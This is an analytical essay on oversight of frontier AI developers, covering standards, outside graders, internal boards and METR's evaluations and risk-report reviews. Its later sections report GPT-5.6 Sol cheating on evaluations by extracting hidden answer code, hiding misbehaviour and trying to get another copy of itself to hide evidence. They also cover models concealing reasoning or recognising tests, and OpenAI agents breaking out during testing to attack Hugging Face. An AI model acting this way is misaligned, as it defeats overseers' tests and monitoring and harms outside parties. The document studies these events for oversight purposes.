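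ISO/IEC 42001 is the main international process standard for AI. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023, through expert committees that include company employees. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, run internal audits and have senior managers review the system. An outside certifier can refuse a certificate if these arrangements are missing. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. The certificate is evidence that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous the models are, because the company chooses its own objectives and its own criteria for acceptable risk.

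The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, is looser still. NIST published it in January 2023 as voluntary guidance, organised around four activities: govern, map, measure and manage. Each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate, and NIST offers no certificate for following the framework. OpenAI describes its approach as "informed by" both ISO 42001 and the NIST framework, which may well be true but would be hard to disprove if it were not.

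Process standards are still useful, because a company that keeps no record of who approved a release is hard to hold to any other standard. The Boeing case shows their limits. Boeing and its regulator followed the established certification process and still approved a dangerous aircraft.

Outcome standards would be better, but nobody knows how to write most of them yet. Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which precautions will be enough. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, and it admits that companies may disagree widely about what a good argument is. This could work if somebody independent judged the argument, but a developer that judges its own argument can make the standard about as strict as it wants.

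Security standards are further developed. RAND, an American research organisation, has described five levels of protection for AI models, defined by the attackers each should withstand. Level four is meant to stop most operations by the most capable hacking groups. Outsiders wrote this standard, and hired hackers can test a company against at least part of it. Anthropic recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line" with level four once AI can largely automate AI research. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research projects, which it could complete without reaching that level.

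### What outside graders have found

Some organisations have written their own criteria and graded the companies against them without being asked. For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers in six areas, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, which used 35 indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or lower. No company received more than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

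SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk, as a percentage of what it considers good practice. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* later applied 65 criteria to twelve companies' frameworks and gave them scores of 8 to 35 per cent. It also estimated that a company which copied the best feature of every rival's framework would reach only 52 per cent. Even so, the companies could improve a good deal by adopting ideas some of them already use.

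The companies didn't write these criteria and can't change them, and they can fail to meet them. The grades still deserve some caution. Graders rely mostly on what companies publish, so they reward a company for describing a precaution well and cannot see whether its staff follow it. Graders also use judgement to set the weights. SaferAI placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the Future of Life Institute placed it well below. They were measuring different things, but a reader who saw only one ranking would think the order was more settled than it is.

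The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its president, Max Tegmark, criticised OpenAI's clause. That doesn't make its grades wrong, and the panel of experts makes them more credible, but I trust the broad finding that every company has serious gaps more than any particular grade.

### Compliance reviews

Until better standards exist, an outsider can at least check whether a company follows its own. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent reviewer assess whether a company adheres to its safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. They also expect drawbacks, including expense, the risk of leaking confidential information and damage to the company's reputation, and suggest limiting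 these with methods borrowed from other industries.

Much of the paper is about practical choices, such as who does the review, what information the reviewer sees, how much the public learns and how the findings affect later releases. For each choice it suggests a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive option, so a company could start small. The proposal is sensible because it doesn't require anyone to agree first on how much safety is enough.

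Anthropic has similarly promised to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments, but not whether the outcomes were good. A self-assessment the company published in October 2024 suggests what such a review might find. Besides the late tests, Anthropic reported that it had replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy. In some tests, it had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step. It also had not designed the tests in one area to give the required safety margin, which was meant to provide warning before a model with six times the computing power reached a threshold.

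Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to one, the missing techniques, by tracking such gaps, and to the other three by changing or clarifying the policy. Some of those changes were probably right, since the original rules were early guesses. But if a review leads mainly to easier rules, compliance will improve without making anyone safer. A reviewer should therefore report both whether the company now complies and what it changed after the last review.

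Even when a company publicly sets itself a precise target, it may still be the one judging whether it met it. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. To Anthropic's credit, it chose a target it could have missed. But it also did the comparison itself, and a compliance reviewer would need to see the findings from both the system and the bounties to say whether it had passed.

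### Could an auditor catch a breach?

Anthropic's current policy requires it to complete an external review whenever one of its risk reports covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust judges that the public version leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully assess the report's conclusions.

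To prove a breach, an auditor would need evidence that Anthropic had reached both of these judgements and that no full review followed. The second part is straightforward to check, because emails, minutes and contracts would show whether nearly all of the requirements for a review were met. Anthropic must send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. The trust must have approved the reviewer, and the reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer must also see an almost unredacted text, and Anthropic must ask for a public commentary within 30 days.

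It is difficult to establish that the duty applied. One way to cross the threshold is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The faster rate must also be more than twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much, plausibly be due in substantial part to automation, and seem likely to lead to further acceleration. An auditor could check the arithmetic, but the normal rate and AI's contribution depend on estimates of what would have happened without significant AI help.

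Reasonable people have already disagreed about whether the threshold has been met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed it, though Anthropic had not said so. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing to American financial regulators that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with a document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic said it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold.

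Both statements can be true, because the threshold can depend on a company's rate of progress rather than on any single model. But the external review requirement applies to reports that cover a highly capable model. If the next risk report, due by February 2027, covers Mythos 5.2 and is heavily redacted, Anthropic could say it never concluded that this model crossed the threshold, so no review was necessary. An auditor could reply that a company can't say it has met the threshold and also say that none of its models counts. The policy supports either reading, and it makes the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, responsible for interpreting it.

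I think an auditor could tell whether Anthropic had carried out a review properly, but often not whether it had wrongly avoided one. It helps that the trust can request a review whatever the company concludes, and METR's work shows that Anthropic sometimes goes further than the clause requires. It would help more to have a simpler rule that required Anthropic to get an external review of every risk report with redactions about automated AI research. An auditor could then establish a breach by finding such a report without a review.

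## Internal review boards, board committees and internal audit

An Anthropic employee interprets the company's safety policy, and other developers similarly rely on insiders. Employees see the test results every day and managers decide what to do about them, while outside assessors are involved only temporarily. Insiders can catch problems that outsiders would never hear about, but this helps only if they can question the managers who want to launch a model and those managers have to take their concerns into account.

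The White House Accord of September 2026 calls for an internal team and a board committee, but companies can choose from at least four kinds of body. A body's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is.

- A management safety group consists of employees who advise executives on launches. The executives appoint it and can overrule it.
- An internal audit unit checks whether other units' controls work. It reports to the board of directors, not to the managers it checks.
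- A board committee consists of directors, who can in principle overrule executives or dismiss them.
- An advisory ethics board brings in outsiders, such as academics and campaigners, to comment on the company's plans. It usually can't force the company to do anything.

### The three lines model

Many large companies, particularly in finance, divide the work of managing and checking risks according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. The first line makes the product and is mainly responsible for managing its risks. The second line provides expertise, and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and tells the board what it finds. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent than any of the three.

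Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the three lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line might be the researchers who train an AI model and run its safety tests. The second might be a risk team that decides which tests the model needs and disputes results that look too good. An internal auditor, the third line, might pick several recent launches, check that staff ran every required test on time, and find out what happened when the risk team objected, but would not normally repeat the tests. Such an auditor should find lapses like Anthropic's late tests in 2024.

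People also use "internal audit" loosely, for any audit by a company's own staff. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term only for the unit that reports to the board. The difference matters because an engineer who reports a fault to the head of product cannot make sure the directors hear about it. A Boeing employee had much the same problem with MCAS.

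Most directors work part-time and depend on management for their information. Internal auditors give them a second source and could also hear concerns from employees. Schuett cites studies from other industries that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, and none of the studies concerns frontier AI.

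He also concedes that internal audit slows people down, that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice, and that senior management can capture it. Capture can be as subtle as a chief auditor avoiding certain subjects because their budget and next promotion depend on the chief executive.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) sets out four kinds of practical choices that AI companies would face: what the auditors examine beyond the models, how much technical information they see, whether they are employees or contractors, and how often they report. A company may want both employees, who are less likely to leak secrets, and contractors, who are less likely to fear for their careers. A yearly audit would suit a bank better than a developer that releases a new model every few months.

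### Six properties of a useful body

Any of the four bodies might restrain management or might merely decorate the company's website. Six properties make most of the difference.

1. **Appointment.** A chief executive who picks the reviewers can pick agreeable ones.
2. **Protection from removal.** Members who could lose their seats after an unwelcome decision will hesitate to make one.
3. **Access to information.** Members need to hear bad news from the staff who discover it, and not only from the executives who summarise it.
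4. **Its own staff.** A part-time member can't read thousands of pages of test records alone.
5. **Power to stop a launch.** Without this, the body has to persuade someone else to act.
6. **Freedom to publish.** A body that can't stop a launch can still make it embarrassing, and outsiders can't judge a body whose work stays secret.

A company gives up little control if it lets directors stop a launch but withholds information and staff, because directors without information have little reason to use their veto.

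Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn in *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) that other teams may look for risks less carefully if they start relying on an ethics board to find them. This would be dangerous if the board has time only for a quick check. They suggest telling everyone plainly what the board does and doesn't examine.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a management group, judges which threats to plan for under the company's Preparedness Framework, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision.

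The group's main advantage is that it is close to the evidence. It does badly on most of the other properties because executives appoint its members and can overrule its advice, and the public learns what it advised only when OpenAI chooses to disclose it. A second line exists to help managers make better decisions. People who do that job well may prevent more harm than any auditor, but they can't hold those managers to account.

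It is also unclear how often the group is involved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a November post, says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and then to release, but it says only that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. The staff who do the underlying analysis also matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

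### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is a board committee and has much more power. OpenAI reorganised it in September 2024 after a 90-day review. The Decoder lists its members at that point as Zico Kolter, the new chair and a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee, which removed a conflict of interest.

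The committee gained outside protection a year later. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later controlled a profit-making company. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. Both set conditions, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) presented as structural reform and action on safety. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) contains the details:

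- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. He may attend all of that board's meetings and receives the information it gets about AI safety.
- The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
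- OpenAI must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority.
- Within a year, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

The notice requirement is better than anything in the companies' safety frameworks, because OpenAI can't weaken the committee without notice before a controversial launch. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. However, the memorandum protects the committee's powers more than it protects the members, since nothing in it stops the nonprofit's board from replacing a member.

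Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, was not impressed. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. At about the same time, Kolter confirmed in an interview that his committee could request delays but would not say whether it ever had, because its proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*

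In May 2026, Kolter testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice. On many other occasions, it had asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said that the company had not resisted.

This is the best public evidence that an internal body at a frontier developer has held back a release. It addresses part of Weissman's complaint and gives a first count of decisions that changed after somebody challenged them, which is the figure Rosenbacke and colleagues wanted. But Kolter did not say which models the committee delayed or why, and the company might have delayed them anyway. The public also learned about the delays only because a court could compel an answer in a founder's lawsuit against the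 company, and few companies will face such a lawsuit.

We can learn less about the committee from OpenAI's best-known decision to hold back a model. In September 2026 the company chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not stay reliably within the limits its users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes an explanation from Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, and does not mention the committee. The committee may have been involved, but management could equally have been cautious without it.

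A veto over releases could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI's agents broke out while the company was still testing them. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it can only respond to problems it hears about. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping was unnecessary. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

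The committee's main weaknesses are probably its limited information and staff support. Kolter is guaranteed access to what the company's board receives, so if executives don't tell the board about a crashed server, the memorandum doesn't ensure that he finds out. He can ask for more, but he has to know what to ask about. The members are part-time, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to helping them, although it had hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

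OpenAI has promised California that the company will supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the people and resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. This protection is weaker than it sounds because almost all of the directors on that board also sit on the company's board, so they would be on both sides of the dispute. Two directors who joined both boards in July also run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

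The committee's membership has since improved. In September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. These views make him an unlikely choice for a chief executive who wanted agreeable reviewers. His statement mentions only the nonprofit's board, so his appointment probably also meets the condition about a second independent director, which was due in late October.

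Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. His own committee falls well short of that standard. It does not publish its decisions, and OpenAI has not explained which of its actions count as "safety and security" matters that need the committee's approval. As of September, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, did not mention that the committee can stop a release. Dismissed researchers addressed a letter to the committee in October, so some people evidently think it can act.

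### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees outside the company who hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board. Christiano was one of the first trustees. The trust doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories.

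Anthropic's trust does well on appointment. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors after consulting it, so the chief executive can't fill the trust with allies. The trust does less well on protection from removal, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its rules without the trustees' consent. Those shareholders are also the most likely to object if the trust costs them money. OpenAI, by contrast, has to notify a public official before it changes its committee's powers.

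Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to see the company's risk reports and request outside reviews, which gives it some useful information, but it can't directly stop a launch. It would have to work through the directors it elected, who also owe duties to the company, and replacing them would take longer than releasing a model.

Anthropic did not need the trustees' consent to drop its pledge in February 2026, since it only has to consult them about changes to its safety policy. The trustees may have agreed with the change, and there are reasonable arguments for it, but the public has no way of knowing whether they objected.

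There is no public record of the trust stopping or delaying a release. Anthropic has delayed models, including Mythos, but Amodei presented that as the company's own choice. The trust may still have influence that is hard to see, since the directors it selected may raise concerns before a vote. But a trust that did nothing would leave the same public record, so outsiders can't give Anthropic much credit for it until the trustees say more.

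### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies mainly on management groups. Under its safety framework, plans for dealing with a dangerous model go to internal councils, including one for responsibility and safety and another for advanced AI. According to Schuett and colleagues, an earlier body, the Institutional Review Committee, played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes. Internal review can therefore shape a release, but it is easier to influence how a company releases a useful scientific tool than to stop a product that competes with ChatGPT.

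These councils resemble OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group on most of the six properties. Google selects the members and decides what to disclose about their work, and none of the councils is publicly known to have stopped a frontier model. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust, so if executives overruled a council, it would have to rely on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which has many other responsibilities.

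### Google's council and Axon's ethics board

In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight outside members would advise it on the ethics of AI. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it.

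The council never reviewed anything, so its collapse doesn't show whether outside advice works, but it does show how much the appointment process matters. Google chose the members without an open process, and many of the people who had to trust the council didn't accept them. Protecting members from removal would not have solved this and might have made it worse, because a company that can't remove a badly chosen member has to choose more carefully.

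Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board for three years. In June 2022 the company announced plans for drones with Tasers that could be used in schools. It had not consulted the board about these plans, and the board had already advised against a smaller trial with the police. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues count this as a failure, which it was for the board. Axon later set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products, with a focus on racial equity.

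But Axon also halted the drone project as the members resigned. They had no veto, and the company had ignored their advice, but they could speak in public and their resignations made the news. Resignation can give an advisory board some power, but only once, and the remaining projects then go ahead without the board. It would have been better for the board to have a right to see major plans before Axon announced them.

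### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had far more formal power than either of these bodies, but its attempt to remove Altman failed. It dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and two of the directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

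Testimony in the Musk trial has revealed more about the board's reasons for removing Altman. Toner described a pattern of behaviour by Altman that included resistance to the board's oversight, Mekelburg and Poritz report in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman under fire over management styles in OpenAI trial*. McCauley said many small interactions had made her doubt whether she could trust what Altman told the directors. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist and a director, confirmed that he had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Fortune (2026) reports. He later signed a letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed.

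A board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive has little effect if the staff and the investors side with him. But the position of OpenAI's directors was weak partly because they told employees so little. If they had been able to publish a clear account of what Altman had concealed, some of the staff might have changed their minds. The directors also had to depend on Altman for information while suspecting that he was misleading them. A good internal audit unit could have reduced this problem.

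The board may also have been wrong. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, but described her criticisms as mostly about management. A law firm that OpenAI's new board relied on found that concerns about product safety had not prompted the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it. The case is therefore weak evidence that commercial pressure overturned a safety decision, but much better evidence that a board can have complete formal authority and be unable to use it.

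The Safety and Security Committee may be in a stronger position because its power is more limited. Dismissing a popular chief executive threatens everyone's jobs and the value of their shares. Delaying a model by a few weeks does not, and Kolter met no resistance when he asked for a delay. But nobody knows what would happen if the committee tried to stop a model that the company needed to keep up with its rivals.

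### Boards whose decisions bind

Meta has accepted binding decisions from outsiders for several years, though on a different subject. Its Oversight Board hears appeals about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. If the board rules that Meta should restore a post, Meta must comply unless this would break the law. Meta pays for the board through a separate trust, which can't remove members for how they decide cases. The board publishes its rulings.

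That covers most of the six properties, and it shows that a technology company can bind itself and survive. But a single post is usually worth almost nothing to Meta, whereas a frontier model may be worth billions of dollars to its developer. The board can make Meta follow its rules in a particular case, but Meta still writes the rules. The board can recommend policy changes, which would matter more, but Meta only has to reply and can refuse. In January 2025, Meta rewrote its rules on hateful conduct without going through its normal procedure, and the board could only criticise the change afterwards.

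Research ethics boards in medicine make decisions that are more like the decision to launch a model. In the United States, most research on human subjects that the government funds or regulates needs a board's approval before it begins. A board must have at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. It can require changes, reject a study or suspend one that is causing harm, and the institution's managers can't approve a study that the board has rejected.

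An important weakness of these boards is that the institution usually appoints most of the members and benefits when research goes ahead. An AI developer's internal board would have the same problem. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could review individual releases in a similar way, assessing the risks itself or commissioning someone else to do so. They note that its value would depend on its expertise, its resources and whether its decisions were binding.

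The medical boards are more credible than their membership suggests, because the law requires them and a regulator supervises them. In 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials found serious faults in how the university's boards reviewed research and suspended nearly all of its federally funded studies on people. An institution that lets its board become a formality can lose many studies, not just the one that went wrong. OpenAI's committee also has some outside protection, because two attorneys general obtained promises about its powers, but no official checks how carefully it reviews a model.

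## What outside examinations can establish

To learn how carefully a company handles its models, an outsider can test a model, criticise the company's own account of the risks, reconstruct an incident, or check the company's practices against a standard. People tend to call all of these "audits", but they provide evidence about different questions, and a sound answer to one may reveal little about the others. METR has done much of the published work of the first three kinds, so most of what the public knows about them comes from METR's descriptions of its own work.

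### Evaluation: GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

An evaluation's findings apply to one model under the conditions of the test. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire METR had used earlier in the year.

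METR's usual measure of ability is a model's time horizon. It estimates how long skilled people take to finish various software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before the model fails at it half the time. With Sol the method broke down, because METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

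| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for these tasks to measure reliably |

It is hard to say which row is right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model hasn't done the task, but it might have done the task honestly if it had tried. Excluding these attempts isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. That helps explain why the interval in the second row extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

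METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, from which it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own tests did not establish it, and some of the evidence came from OpenAI, which wanted to release the model.

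METR concentrated on what Sol could do because it thinks limited ability, more than good intentions, currently keeps models from causing a catastrophe. It still learned that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents to METR in which Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and disclosed the misbehaviour, which meant it would probably notice something worse.

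METR points out that if evaluators see much less misbehavior in the next model, it may be better behaved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional evaluation before release cannot distinguish these explanations, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

METR also evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and published a summary on 22 September 2026. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists both evaluations as partnerships with the developer. METR accepts access and free use of the models for such work, but no payment. It has to start again with each model, since a result for Sol in June is not evidence about a different company's model in September. The Sol result is also not evidence about the models that OpenAI had at the time and did not plan to release, a limitation that mattered within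 weeks.

### Review: Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer starts from the developer's argument and asks whether the evidence supports the conclusion. The work is mostly reading and asking questions. A review's main advantage over an evaluation is that it can cover things nobody can test through an interface, such as how a company trained its model or monitors its own use of AI.

METR's first such review was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Sabotage risk is the risk that a model will act on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible for the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025. It considered nine ways sabotage might happen, including a model poisoning its successors' training data. It also made three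 general claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was very low, but disagreed with part of the argument about hidden reasoning. Anthropic thought that a model with bad motives would have to work out how to conceal them, and that this would show up in its chain of thought. METR replied that a model could learn during training to conceal its motives without writing out how, and could similarly learn to recognise a test without writing that it had. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, so the disagreement lowered its confidence slightly and did not change its conclusion.

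METR sorted its objections by whether they would change the report's main conclusion. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones. The published version lists 9 minor issues, 3 significant ones, and none that METR called critical. Anthropic had revised its report between the two versions, so someone who reads only the final documents will underestimate how much the review achieved.

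The best example is METR's questioning of Anthropic about training. If a company penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to write something innocent while doing the same thing as before, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will learn less. METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other assumptions, that it had not done this. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report. Anthropic found the problem itself, after METR followed up on an answer that people inside the company had given too quickly. A lot of useful outside scrutiny probably works this way.

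METR had less success in checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs matched, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly encouraging. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had effectively gone into the newer models.

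Anthropic removed some material from the public report, including details of how it filters data and trains models, how its models differ from one another and how its internal research is going. METR read both versions and said publicly that the redactions were fairly small, marked in the right places and justified on balance. The only redactions that mattered to METR's assessment covered the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an earlier model and Opus 4. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the latter, and Anthropic added some information about it. Readers still have to trust METR about what the redacted passages contain, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

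In March 2026 METR reviewed a second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the unredacted text and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Its main doubt was whether Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were sensitive enough, because the model might have realised that it was being tested (METR, 2026). METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

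### A right conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR's sharpest disagreement came in May, in a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

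METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. But it agreed because other evidence had appeared since Anthropic released the model. METR's own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found the same in a second version of the review, which took account of changes that Anthropic planned to make. Anthropic was probably right about Opus 4.6, but the evidence that supported its conclusion arrived after the release, too late to inform its decision. This timing matters more than whether METR agreed with Anthropic, because a company that reasons this way about a more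 dangerous model could be wrong and find out afterwards.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, was 186 pages long. The report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published a review of the section on this risk on 20 October and of the section on automated research on 5 November.

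METR's two reviews did not cover the whole report. The August report also dealt with chemical and biological weapons, and in that part Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier. Classifiers are automated filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Someone who heard that METR had reviewed the August report might assume that METR had examined that part too. A review covers only the sections the reviewer agreed to read, and it can do little about a fault the developer doesn't yet know about, because the developer's account won't mention it.

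### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, combined testing and reviewing to answer the broader question of whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment". A rogue deployment is a group of agents that runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission.

The exercise assessed companies rather than products, and covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied confidential information about what those models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast its work was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their confidential information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public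 report. It also drew on public sources and on tests of models already on sale. Companies have invited outsiders to test their internal monitoring, and those outsiders have found weaknesses in it.

METR grouped the evidence into means (the harmful things agents can do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they would succeed despite the company's safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

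The prediction looks reasonable given what happened at OpenAI in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, because OpenAI itself had started them. But hundreds of them worked together for days on something nobody had authorised, and OpenAI did not notice.

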